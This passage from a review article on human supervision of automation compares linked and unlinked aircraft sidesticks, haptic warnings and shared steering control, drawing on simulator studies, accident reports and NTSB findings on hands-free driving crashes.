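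In all five incorrect takeovers, the pilot failed to press the takeover button. The linked sticks didn't require a button press, so nobody could make this mistake with them. The difference between 16 and four *correct* takeovers therefore combines the effect of feeling the other pilot's commands with the effect of not needing a button. The difference between 16 and nine total takeovers is a fairer measure of how much the link helped pilots notice that they needed to take over.

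Even an incorrect takeover could have worked if the flying pilot's stick was in neutral, because adding its input to the monitor's would have left the monitor's command unchanged. Two of the five pilots did make the landing worse, but they did so by pushing the stick forward.

### Where the monitors' hands were

DLR's participants had to keep a hand or fingertips on the stick, so all of them could feel it move. Wolfert's briefing left hand placement to airline procedure, so some participants may have felt the stick only when they reached for it, and others may have seen it move beside them.

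At least some of Wolfert's participants were following the stick closely. In a second experiment, on take-off, two pilots objected within half a second of the stick reaching its rear limit, and one of them said "watch stick". Wolfert filmed the monitor's stick from four angles, so the recordings might show which pilots were holding it. Comparing pilots who had a hand on the stick with those who didn't would separate the value of feeling it move from the value of seeing it move.

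### A stick that did not move

Linked sticks made pilots more likely to intervene when the flare was missed, even though a command display usually cannot reveal a failure to act.

They could do so because pilots know when a flare is due. In a normal landing, a linked stick moves back under the monitor's hand shortly before touchdown. If it stays still at that moment, something is wrong. An unlinked stick stays still in every landing, so the monitor can't learn anything from its stillness. The lack of movement may have been especially noticeable in Wolfert's experiment, because the flying pilot had been steering by hand throughout the approach and then stopped.

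The DLR results suggest that a missing movement is still harder to notice than a wrong one. One participant said he found it easier to perceive the inputs that led to a nose-high landing than those that led to a hard landing. He thought the stick's movement made little difference for the hard landings.

This kind of cue would be much weaker in a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. The brake pedal has no fixed time to move, so the driver can tell that its stillness is wrong only after seeing the pedestrian and judging that the car should be slowing down.

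### Too much stick at take-off

Wolfert's take-off experiment tested a wrong command with the same 20 pilots. As the aircraft reached take-off speed, the flying pilot pulled the stick fully back and held it there for ten seconds. A normal take-off needs no more than 75% of full travel. If nobody intervened, the nose rose so fast that the tail hit the runway (a tailstrike).

Participants prevented the tailstrike in 14 of 20 take-offs (70%) with linked sticks and in 4 of 20 (20%) with unlinked ones. Twelve gave a spoken warning before the tail touched when the sticks were linked, but only one did so when they weren't.

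The timing suggests that the pilots responded to the stick. Successful takeovers with linked sticks came an average of 2.4 seconds after the pull began, at about the time the nose was just starting to rise faster than the normal maximum of 3 degrees per second. Until then, the view outside would have shown little wrong, but the stick had been further back than normal for more than a second.

Two features of the experiment probably made the link look more useful than it would be in flight. The simulator did not move, so participants could not feel the aircraft rotating, and Wolfert thinks that many of them never noticed the tailstrike when the sticks were unlinked. Wolfert also had the pilots start the take-off 20 knots too slow, to delay the tailstrike from about 2.4 seconds to 3.4 seconds. At normal speed, even the average successful pilot with linked sticks would have acted just as the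 tail touched the runway.

### Why the two laboratories disagree

Linked controls did not lead pilots to take over sooner at DLR, but many pilots at Coventry took over only when the controls were linked. The results may differ because the pilots had different reasons to miss an error in each experiment.

DLR's participants had seen a demonstration of a hard landing and a nose-high landing. They knew the flying pilot would make mistakes, and eight of the ten landings they monitored were bad. They were waiting for something to go wrong below 50 feet, so they hardly needed help to notice it. The moving stick could have changed only the timing of their response, and their operating procedures allowed little variation in that.

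Wolfert's participants monitored six flights, four of which included a deliberate error. They were probably more suspicious than pilots on an ordinary flight, but they had less reason to expect a particular mistake. A moving stick could help them notice an error they would otherwise have missed. The takeover button is another difference, because DLR's participants could take over by force alone with both kinds of stick.

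The two results are therefore compatible. A link may greatly help a pilot who would otherwise miss an error but barely help one who is already looking for it. But 12 pilots at one laboratory and 20 at another are too few to settle the matter, and Wolfert's flying pilot always knew which sticks he was using. Wolfert checked one way this could have affected the results and found that the aircraft descended at almost the same speed with both types of stick.

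### From a pilot's errors to an autopilot's

In both experiments, a human made the error. An autopilot's error would produce much the same physical cue, because a back-driven stick moves in the same way whether a person or an autopilot issues the command. A sudden, full backward pull by an autopilot would probably alert a pilot with a hand on the stick at least as well as the same pull by a colleague.

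Much of the rest may not apply to supervisors of automation. A monitoring pilot can warn a colleague aloud. With linked sticks, participants who spoke before taking over did so an average of 0.83 seconds earlier, and the colleague might correct the mistake in that time. An autopilot will not respond to a spoken warning, so the supervisor has to disconnect or override it.

The errors also came at brief, familiar moments. Airline pilots know when they are taking off or landing, how the controls should move and what will happen if they don't. The driver of an automated car may supervise for an hour without knowing when an error will occur. By then the driver may have stopped paying attention to the moving wheel, though neither experiment tested this.

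The mistakes were also large, as the flying pilot either did nothing or pulled the stick as far as it would go. An autopilot following a false signal may move the controls by a normal amount and in a normal way, so a pilot could feel every movement without noticing anything odd.

Trust can also keep a monitoring pilot from acting on the signal. Wolfert originally had a twenty-first participant, a close friend of the flying pilot who trusted him too much to ever intervene. Wolfert excluded these results, which is understandable in a comparison of sticks, but people who supervise a reliable machine for months may come to trust it in much the same way.

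### Accident statistics

If the missing link makes it harder to catch errors, aircraft with passive sidesticks might have more accidents of the kinds in Wolfert's experiments. To test this, Wolfert collected reports on commercial jets from 72 national accident investigators for 2009 to 2018. Wolfert excluded accidents caused by weather, mechanical faults or unusually high workload, which left 40 hard landings and 129 tailstrikes.

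| | Aircraft with passive sidesticks |
|---|---|
| Share of jet flights | 31% |
| Share of hard landings | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Share of tailstrikes | 42% (54 of 129) |

Per flight, aircraft with passive sidesticks had about twice as many hard landings and about 1.6 times as many tailstrikes as other jets. Both differences were statistically significant. Hard landings were still rare, at about one in every 7.5 million flights across both groups.

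These figures cannot show that the missing link was the cause. Airbus built most aircraft with passive sidesticks, so the comparison is largely between Airbus and other manufacturers, whose aircraft differ in many ways. For example, Airbus computers change how the aircraft responds to the stick close to the ground, just before the pilot flares. That change might make a good landing harder whether or not the other pilot can feel the stick.

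The pilots who made hard landings with passive sidesticks also had less experience on the aircraft type, averaging 939 hours compared with 2,660 for the others. Five of the 19 sidestick accidents happened on training flights, compared with one of the other 21.

Inexperience could itself result partly from unlinked controls. Wolfert describes an experiment by Rees and Harris in which 20 trainees learned to fly with linked or unlinked controls, and the unlinked controls seemed to hinder those who used them. Linking the controls might therefore prevent accidents by helping pilots learn to land, even if it did nothing for monitoring.

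A better clue is that only 21% of the hard landings with passive sidesticks followed an unstable approach, compared with 74% of the other hard landings. In most of the sidestick accidents, the landing went wrong in the flare, when the monitoring pilot has the least time and would gain most from feeling the stick. But this pattern would also appear if Airbus's change in stick response made the flare harder.

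Investigators or the monitoring pilots named the inability to perceive the other pilot's inputs as a factor in five of the 19 accidents. If aircraft with passive sidesticks had the same rate of hard landings as other jets, there would have been about nine accidents. Preventing all five by linking the sticks would have removed only about half of the excess. The true share could be larger, because an investigator may not think to mention a cue that the cockpit never had.

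Wolfert also checked whether aircraft shape could explain the difference in tailstrikes, since a long tail is more likely to hit the runway, and found no significant relationship. However, the comparison covered only about ten aircraft types, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Air France 447 and Turkish Airlines 1951

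Two crashes in 2009 are often relevant to arguments about moving controls, and they point in opposite directions.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with unlinked sidesticks, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flying pilot then made repeated nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed, lost lift and fell.

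The monitoring pilot saw from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing and told the flying pilot to go back down, but he could not feel that the nose-up inputs were continuing. According to Wolfert, the BEA thought he probably could not have worked out what the flying pilot was aiming for. The BEA also noted that one pilot has difficulty following the other's sidestick inputs, and that the aircraft's attitude is hard to monitor at night or in cloud.

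A linked stick might have shown him why the aircraft was not recovering, if he had a hand on it. In an earlier simulator experiment based on this accident, Uehara and Niedermeier found that following the stick's movements by hand could improve a monitoring pilot's awareness. But the crew of flight 447 also failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, although a stall warning sounded for almost a minute. Knowing what the stick was commanding might not have been enough, because the crew did not know what command was needed. This was also a human error, since the automation had already handed over control.

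Turkish Airlines flight 1951 is a closer match for supervising automation. The Boeing 737 crashed on approach to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report traced the accident to a faulty altimeter, which showed a height of minus 8 feet when the aircraft was almost 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, responded as if the aircraft were about to touch down and moved the thrust levers to idle.

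On a 737 the thrust levers move with the autothrottle's commands, so the pilots could have seen or felt the wrong command. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed how far the speed was falling until the stall warning shook the control column at about 460 feet, and they did not recover in time.

The aircraft was above its normal descent path and had to lose both height and speed, so the crew expected idle power, and the levers' movement did not look like an error when it happened. The levers should have moved forward again once the aircraft had slowed to its approach speed of 144 knots, but they stayed at idle.

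This was a missing movement, like the missed flare in Wolfert's experiment, but there was no familiar moment at which a pilot would expect the levers to move. To recognise that their position was wrong, a pilot had to know that the speed had dropped below 144 knots. A pilot who wasn't checking the speed would have felt nothing change, and checking it would have revealed the problem without the levers.

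## Forces that resist, shake or push

On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the crew missed the thrust levers' wrong position but noticed when the control column shook. The shaking did not copy any command. A device produced it because the aircraft was about to stall. Designers can add other forces that nudge the control, make it harder to move or push it, and some of these act on the vehicle as well as on the person:

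| Signal | What triggers it | What the person feels | Effect on the vehicle | How to override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | The wing is close to stalling | The column rattles | None | Nothing to override |
| Force pulse on a stick | The aircraft leaves its safe range | One short tick | Almost none | Hold the stick still |
| Added stiffness | The aircraft gets closer to a limit | The stick is harder to move | None, unless the pilot moves the stick less | Push or pull harder |
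| Brake or steering pulse | A predicted collision or lane departure | A jolt of braking or a twist of the wheel | Slows or turns it slightly | Press the accelerator or hold the wheel |
| Stick pusher | The wing is about to stall or has stalled | The column moves forward | Lowers the nose | Pull harder or disconnect the pusher |
| Haptic shared control | Nothing, as it runs all the time | A pull towards the automation's chosen angle | Steers it, unless the person resists | Steer against the pull |

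### Shakers and pushers

Stick shakers have been in use since the Second World War, according to *Preliminary Studies in Haptic Displays for Rear-End Collision Avoidance System* (Tijerina, Johnston and colleagues, 2000). The angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, usually triggers the shaker. A wing stalls when this angle gets too large, whatever the reason. A shaker can therefore reveal the result of an error that no device has identified, such as the autothrottle error on flight 1951, but only when the aircraft is already close to stalling.

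Shaking has no direction, so the pilot has to remember that it means "lower the nose". Some aircraft also have a stick pusher, which moves the column forward. Pilots can still resist it, as happened on Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo on 12 February 2009. The crew did not notice the aircraft losing speed while the autopilot held its altitude. When the shaker came on and the autopilot disconnected, the captain pulled back, and he then pulled against the stick pusher too. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's response to the shaker, which it thought was consistent with startle and confusion.

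A shaker can also give a false alarm. On Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor kept the captain's column shaking for most of the flight. The same false reading made the automation repeatedly push the nose down. The shaking was a strong warning of a nonexistent stall, and it did not help the pilots identify the automation error.

### Ticks and stiffness near the limits of flight

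An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles of attack and loads within which it can fly safely. In many fly-by-wire aircraft, computers limit the pilot's commands near the edges of the envelope. A passive sidestick feels the same whether or not the computers are limiting the pilot's commands.

Van Baelen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology designed force feedback to make these limits easier to feel. When the aircraft leaves a safe inner region, the pilot feels a single tick in the stick. If the pilot keeps steering towards the limit, the stick becomes stiffer. It also shakes at low speed, and its neutral position moves when the aircraft flies much too slowly or too fast.

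The ticks effectively alerted pilots that they had left the safe region, and the extra stiffness helped show how close they were to the limit. Pilots did notably worse when the researchers removed the cues. This may mean they had come to depend on the cues, but performance would also fall if the cues had simply been useful. It would be worrying if pilots who lost the cues flew worse than pilots who never had them.

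Added stiffness is also a poor way to alert a supervisor whose hand is at rest, because the force from a spring-like stick is its stiffness multiplied by how far the person moves it. If a pilot needs 10 newtons to move a stick by 5°, doubling the stiffness raises this to 20 newtons, but a pilot who isn't moving the stick feels no extra force. Stiffness can therefore discourage an operator from making a wrong movement, while a tick or a shake can be felt even when the operator isn't moving the stick.

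Tijerina and colleagues describe an accelerator pedal that pushes back when the driver is too close to the car ahead, but they point out that drivers using cruise control probably have their foot off the pedal.

### A jolt from the brakes

A brake pulse avoids this problem because the driver feels the whole car slow down. Tijerina and colleagues tested pulses in which the deceleration rose steadily and then stopped. If the deceleration rises at a rate *J* for a time *D*, it peaks at *JD* and the car slows by ½*JD*².

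In the first test, six drivers stopped the car whenever they noticed a brake pulse. The researchers preferred a pulse that rose at 0.32 g per second for 0.65 seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This pulse peaks at about 0.21 g, roughly a quarter of the deceleration in an emergency stop. It slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h, so it serves mainly as a signal, and the driver still has to do nearly all the braking.

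The researchers then tested how seven other drivers responded in traffic. The drivers followed a towed imitation of a car's rear end at about 68 km/h while entering destinations into a navigation system. Adaptive cruise control kept them two seconds behind it, so they steered but only supervised their speed. In some trials, the imitation car braked to a stop with its brake lights disabled, and in others the pulse was a false alarm.

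When the car ahead really braked, drivers responded to the traffic, and the strength of the pulse had no significant effect on how hard they braked. When the pulse was a false alarm, drivers braked in 20 of 63 trials (32%). That rate depends a good deal on one driver, who braked in eight of nine false alarms. The other six drivers braked in 12 of 54 (22%).

Longer pulses caused more unnecessary braking. Drivers braked after 10 of the 21 longest false pulses, but only 4 of the 21 shortest. The braking was usually mild. Even with the pulses that rose fastest, drivers who braked slowed by only 3.2 km/h on average, and the pulse itself may have caused part of that. But these tests took place on a closed track, and unnecessary braking is more dangerous with a lorry close behind.

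Researchers have also considered brake pulses for other hazards. In *Effects of Haptic and Auditory Warnings on Driver Intersection Behavior and Perception*, Brown (2005) compared five versions to find which most often got drivers to stop at an intersection.

Automatic braking can also be the error. The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* describes complaints that Teslas had braked suddenly with nothing ahead. Most of the drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. In this rare case, a supervisor needs no added display to notice a wrong command, because the whole body feels the result almost immediately.

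### Steering torques that drivers misread

A steering pulse can indicate which way to steer. Sato, Goto and colleagues, in *A Study on a Lane Departure Warning System Using a Steering Torque*, describe a Toyota design that twists the wheel slightly towards the centre of the lane while affecting the car's path as little as possible. *Development of a Haptic Intervention System for Unintended Lane Departure* (2003) presents a similar system whose torque is meant to convey the steering angle needed to return to the lane.

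Drivers do not always understand warnings given through the steering wheel. Suzuki and Jansson (2003), in *An analysis of driver's steering behaviour during auditory or haptic warnings*, tested a pulsing torque on the wheel. *Haptic warning signals at the steering wheel* (Beruscha, Augsburg and Manstetten, 2011), a review of more than 20 studies, reports that 50% of steering responses in that test went against the torque when drivers did not know what the warning meant. The share never fell below 25%, even when they knew.

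These are shares of steering responses, not of drivers. We would expect an even split if the torque conveyed no direction. Suzuki and Jansson thought some drivers had mistaken the torque for a disturbance such as a gust of wind, which a driver would normally steer against. Beruscha and colleagues blame the signal rather than the drivers, because it resembles a gust.

The rate of misreading varies between designs. In another study in the review, by Kopf, drivers misread the direction in only 7% of cases. The review also describes a design that deliberately twists the wheel the wrong way so that drivers steer the right way by reflex. Some drivers responded in 60 to 70 milliseconds, too fast for a deliberate decision. A designer therefore can't assume that people will follow a sudden torque, or that they will resist it.

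A torque without vibration can also be hard to notice, because the road constantly produces torques of its own. In one experiment in the review, drivers missed 32% of torque warnings, and 33% of their reactions were to torque warnings that had not occurred. They recognised more than 98% of warnings that shook the wheel back and forth.

Combining vibration with torque can be effective. *Lane departure warning systems help drowsy drivers avoid crashes* (2006) reports an experiment in which people drove for three hours. All four warnings tested cut reaction times almost in half, and steering vibration with torque worked best. But reacting quickly helps only if the driver turns the right way. The two findings are compatible, because vibration can wake a driver without making the direction of the torque any clearer.

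A steering torque would be even more ambiguous for a supervisor, because it could come from the road, the automation's ordinary steering or a warning about that steering. If the automation is drifting left and a separate monitor turns the wheel right, the supervisor has to work out which one is correct. Vibration is at least clearly a warning.

### How haptic shared control divides the steering

In haptic shared control, the automation's force is part of the steering all the time. Three torques act on the wheel:

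*driver's torque* + *automation's torque* + *road's torque* = *wheel's inertia* × *its angular acceleration*

When the torques balance, the wheel stops accelerating. To see who decides the angle, suppose the driver and the automation each act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a preferred angle. Let *D* be the driver's preferred angle and *A* the automation's, and let *h* and *k* be the stiffnesses of their springs. If we ignore the road's torque, the wheel settles at:

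θ = (*hD* + *kA*)/(*h* + *k*)

This is a weighted average in which the stiffer side counts for more. Suppose the automation wants to go straight and the driver wants to turn the wheel 30° to avoid an obstacle. If the driver's arms are relaxed and half as stiff as the automation, the wheel turns 10°. If they are tense and four times as stiff, it turns 24°. The driver can reach 30° by tensing further or aiming for a larger angle.

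The designer has to choose the automation's stiffness, *k*. Stiffer automation follows its own path more accurately but is harder to correct when the path is wrong. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie set the stiffness at 1.2 newton metres per radian and capped the torque at 0.82 Nm, which the automation reached when the wheel was 39° from its preferred angle. On a wheel with a 20 cm radius, the maximum torque amounts to about 4 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a full 400 g tin, so almost any driver could overcome it.

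Other designs push harder as a disagreement continues. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, used this rule:

*automation's torque* = *k*ₚ(*A* − θ) + *k*ᵢ × (the sum of *A* − θ over time)

The first term is the spring. The second grows while the driver holds the wheel away from the automation's angle, and resets once the two angles match. This helps the automation overcome a steady disturbance, but also makes it more persistent when it is wrong. To reduce conflict, the automation made a new plan about every 0.3 seconds, starting from the wheel's actual angle. If the driver began to steer around an obstacle on the left, the next plan could do the same.

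### Why the hand is no longer passive

In shared control, unlike with a command display, the driver's hand changes the steering even if the driver hasn't noticed an error. The hand's stiffness is *h* in the formula, and *h* is zero only if the hand moves freely with the wheel.

In the lane-drift example, the automation's wrong command takes the car to the line in 1.9 seconds. If the driver is holding the wheel straight, with arms as stiff as the automation, the wheel turns only half as far and the sideways acceleration halves. The car then takes 2.7 seconds to reach the line, which gives the driver an extra 0.8 seconds even if they haven't detected the error.

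A driver who holds the wheel straight also halves a *correct* swerve by the automation. If the automation is steering around an object that the driver hasn't seen, this makes a collision more likely.

What the driver feels also depends on how they hold the wheel. A relaxed hand moves with the wheel and meets little force, while a hand held still feels more force and less movement. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe drivers tightening their grip and tensing opposing muscles to take more control, and relaxing to give it back.

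A person in shared control therefore operates the vehicle jointly with the automation. The driver already has part of the control and can take more, so no separate takeover is needed. This is an advantage when an error leaves two seconds to respond, but it also makes experiments on shared control indirect evidence about people who only supervise.

### Obstacles that only one of them can see

Griffiths and Gillespie had 11 people steer a simulated vehicle with one hand at 15 mph (24 km/h), following the centre line and avoiding obstacles placed on it. In half the trials, automation helped with the steering. It could not detect the obstacles, so it pulled towards them, and the drivers knew that they alone were responsible for avoiding them.

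With the automation's help, drivers followed the path at least 30% more accurately. To measure how much drivers needed to look at the road, the researchers blanked the screen in some trials and had them press a key for one-second glimpses. The automation reduced this visual demand by 29%. In a separate test, it helped drivers identify the location of a tone 18 milliseconds faster, a very small gain.

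The reduction in visual demand is good if it lets the driver check for hazards elsewhere, but a driver who simply looks at the road less may miss obstacles, and the automation in this experiment relied on the driver to see every one. The drivers expected obstacles every 20 to 80 metres, so they had a strong reason to keep looking.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested errors by both the driver and the automation. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at 10 m/s along a track with ten obstacles per run. Six obstacles were visible to both the driver and the automation, two were invisible to the driver, and two were invisible to the automation. The driver had about four seconds to avoid each visible obstacle.

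The study compared three ways of combining the driver and the automation. In "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over. In haptic shared control, both steered through the wheel.

| Arrangement | Who starts a change of control | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Driver, with a button | Worst when the automation missed an obstacle |
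| Active Safety | Automation | Worst when the driver could not see an obstacle |
| Haptic shared control | Either, through force on the wheel | Best overall |

The Autopilot result is the most relevant to supervisors. The drivers knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every run, but they still did worst when they had to watch and then take over. Pressing a button may have delayed their response, or they may have noticed the error later because they weren't steering. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

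Combining the driver and the automation reduced collisions when one of them missed an obstacle, compared with that one steering alone, but sometimes caused collisions with obstacles that both could detect. The torque balance suggests how this could happen in shared control. If the driver tries to turn the wheel 20° left to pass on the left, the automation's target is 20° right and both are equally stiff, the wheel stays straight and the vehicle hits the obstacle. Frequent replanning makes such a deadlock less likely but doesn't rule it out.

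### A crawler on the seabed

Wang (2014), in *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining*, compared shared control with supervision. Twelve people operated a simulated 16-tonne mining crawler with one joystick for each track. They had to follow a planned path, avoid 12 obstacles that appeared seven seconds before the crawler would hit them, and recover from an unexpected slip at the end. They also responded to signals on a second screen.

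Each person did this with manual control, with guiding forces on the joysticks (shared control), and as a supervisor who stepped in when necessary (supervisory control). On the ordinary stretches between obstacles, shared and supervisory control both improved steering compared with manual control. Supervisory control also significantly reduced steering effort, but Wang concluded that it appreciably reduced people's awareness when they had to avoid an obstacle or recover from the slip. Shared control improved steering without this side effect.

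The crawler's top speed was 1 m/s, and seven seconds is far more time than a driver usually has in a lane drift, so supervision had a drawback even with a fairly generous time budget. However, the slip occurred in all three conditions, and only the first slip could have been a complete surprise. Operators also gave up less steering effort under Wang's shared control than under supervision. An operator on a ten-hour shift might prefer to give up more, even with some loss of awareness.

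### Does steady force keep people engaged or make them dependent?

Supporters argue that people stay involved in a task when they can feel the automation's actions and change them immediately. The experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues and by Wang support this, at least in comparison with supervision. Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite Itoh and colleagues, who argue that feeling the wheel lets drivers quickly understand an automation error and correct it by changing how firmly they hold it.

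Critics have three main objections, the first being that people come to rely on the force. The results of Van Baelen and colleagues support this, and there is also some evidence that drivers respond to the added safety by driving faster. In a driving experiment at Delft, continuous steering guidance improved lane keeping, but people drove about 7 km/h faster with it. Guidance that acted only when they strayed too far also improved lane keeping and did not significantly raise their speed. This is a reason to use force more sparingly, although drivers then lose the continuous information that supporters value.

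The second objection is that the driver and the system can fight over the wheel. *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior* cites research in which such conflict led to oscillations and poor lane keeping. It also cites an experiment in which lane-keeping assistance made steering steadier than manual driving, so conflict is a risk but not inevitable. Deylen, in *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, counts a high override force as a sign of poor design. Drivers who have to fight the system too often may also switch it off.

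The third objection is that a force pulls people towards the automation's own errors. In *Reliance on haptic assistance reflected in haptic cue weighting*, Gibo, Plaisier and colleagues (2018) measured how far people follow a force that may be wrong. Sixteen people reached for a hidden target using two cues to its position, a mark on a screen and a guiding force. Both cues had random errors, with a standard deviation of 1.6 cm for the mark and either 0.8 cm or 3.2 cm for the force.

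If both cues are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate strategy is to aim between them, with a weight on the force of:

1.6² / (1.6² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation, in centimetres, of the force's errors. The ideal weights are 80% for the reliable force and 20% for the unreliable one. A representative participant's weights were close to the ideal, at 83% and 30%. Participants who were told the force's reliability adjusted faster than those who had to learn it from experience.

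Although this behavior is sensible, it means that the more reliable the automation has been, the further people may follow it into a rare error. If the force is suddenly wrong by 5 cm, a person who gives it 83% of the weight misses by about 4.2 cm, while a person who gives it 30% misses by 1.5 cm. People might notice a large discrepancy and ignore the force, but on a motorway they could fail to notice a small steering error until the car had drifted a long way.

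Supporters of shared control have the better evidence on errors that people expect. But in the experiments that favour it, drivers met obstacles or automation errors every few seconds or minutes, and nobody used the system long enough to become complacent. The critics' case is strongest for reliable automation used over long periods, which neither side has tested.

One compromise is to let the person change how strongly the automation steers. Goodrich and colleagues modelled this on riding a horse. With "loose reins", the automation does most of the flying and the pilot feels its actions through the stick. If the pilot keeps applying firm input, the system switches to "tight reins", which gives the pilot most of the control. This makes an error easier to override once the pilot resists it, but a pilot who hasn't noticed the error stays on loose reins, where the automation's pull is strongest.

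## From feeling the signal to taking over

A supervisor who feels a signal still has to look in the right place, understand what is wrong, choose a response, take control and make a correction of the right size. Each step takes time, and people can stop at any of them. For example, a driver may look up promptly but never steer, or take hold of the wheel but turn it too late.

### Looking up for long enough

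*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a driver who received two alerts shortly before a fatal crash. On the night of 24 February 2024, he was supervising a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The car was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. It hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the crash.

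A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes. After he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds, the car displayed a warning and sounded a chime. It did this 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. If he had kept looking away, the alerts would have escalated to a continuous sound, a haptic alert and finally braking. But a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset the timer.

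At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 m ahead. During the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the central screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His three glances at the road lasted no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system classified him as attentive and gave no further alert. He later said he did not recall any alerts, and told police he had seen "a black thing".

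Both alerts were reminders to watch the road, not warnings about the Honda. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, partly to avoid false alarms. The automatic emergency braking did not detect a hazard. The module that should have recorded any forward collision warning saved no data about the crash, so it can't show whether one sounded.

Earlier in the drive, the car had twice displayed a message asking the same driver to hold the wheel, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds. But minutes later, he did not respond at all to a hazard that he had to find for himself.

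In the report's other crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, a driver using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two people died, and again neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The NTSB blamed alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in her line of sight to the road, so she could have used the phone without setting off an alert.

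The NTSB recommended that Ford's systems detect many short distractions that add up over time. An earlier seat vibration might have been harder to ignore than a chime, but it would not have solved the San Antonio problem if a 0.2-second glance still reset the timer.

An alert can also tell the driver what to look for. In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski compared alerts based only on the driver's gaze with a system that also described the situation ahead, by voice and in text projected in front of the driver. Both systems could vibrate the seat. In the seconds before a takeover, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time with the descriptions and 58% without them. However, with the descriptions they also looked away more while the automation was driving (60% of the time, compared with 52%), perhaps because they relied on the system to tell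 them when to look. Only seven people took part, and the two systems also followed different rules for when to alert the driver.

### Watching the hazard and waiting

Even a driver who looks at the hazard may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of these, 76 drivers spent 30 minutes supervising an automated car they believed was highly reliable. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation.

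The car ahead then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary balloon car or garbage bag about three seconds away. The supervised car did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The researchers had told the drivers to supervise continuously and given objects in the lane as an example of when to intervene. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where the experiment required it, their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that the problem was a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. In a follow-up analysis, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to handle it.

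Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the 76 drivers to time their responses. Of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel, nine crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). All but two of the 30 had their hands on the wheel when the event began, so at least seven of the nine who crashed had their hands in place and had been clearly instructed to intervene.

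The table gives median times before the car reached the object:

| Drivers | First visible sign of surprise | Started steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 7.5 s before | 1.3 s before |
| Hands not required | 7.6 s before | 1.6 s before |
| High trust that the automation would cope | 7.6 s before | 1.1 s before |
| Low trust that the automation would cope | 7.3 s before | 1.9 s before |

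Limited visibility explains part of the gap of about six seconds between surprise and steering. The object came into view at a crest about 11 seconds away, but the car ahead then hid it again, and it was fully visible only for the last 2.5 seconds. The typical low-trust driver began to steer 0.6 seconds after it became fully visible, and the typical high-trust driver after 1.4 seconds.

At 70 km/h, that difference of 0.8 seconds meant the high-trust driver was about 21 m from the object, compared with about 37 m for the low-trust driver. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 24 m to stop from that speed, so by then the high-trust driver could avoid a crash only by steering around the object.

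Among drivers whose hands were off the wheel, those with low trust took hold of it 2.4 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.2 seconds for those with high trust. Seven of the 21 drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and only 11 started to steer. Every driver who avoided the object began to steer at least a second before reaching it.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the automation to brake wait longer as an obstacle grows larger in their view, because they would see the same thing just before the car braked. This is plausible, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, and a driver who had just hit a bag may have reported trust in the automation partly as a way to explain the crash.

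Comparing the two objects gives better evidence that noticing sooner does not guarantee acting sooner. Drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier when the object was a car than when it was a bag, but they did not take hold of the wheel or start steering significantly earlier. A haptic alert that helped drivers notice two seconds sooner might likewise not make them respond any sooner if they then waited for the automation to act.

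These results don't rule out a benefit from keeping hands on the wheel. With so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hands-on rule runs from about 17 percentage points fewer crashes to 25 points more. The automation had also failed to act, so drivers had no wrong wheel movement to feel. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) in which the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers in that experiment intervened more successfully if the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to watch the road.

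### Choosing a response

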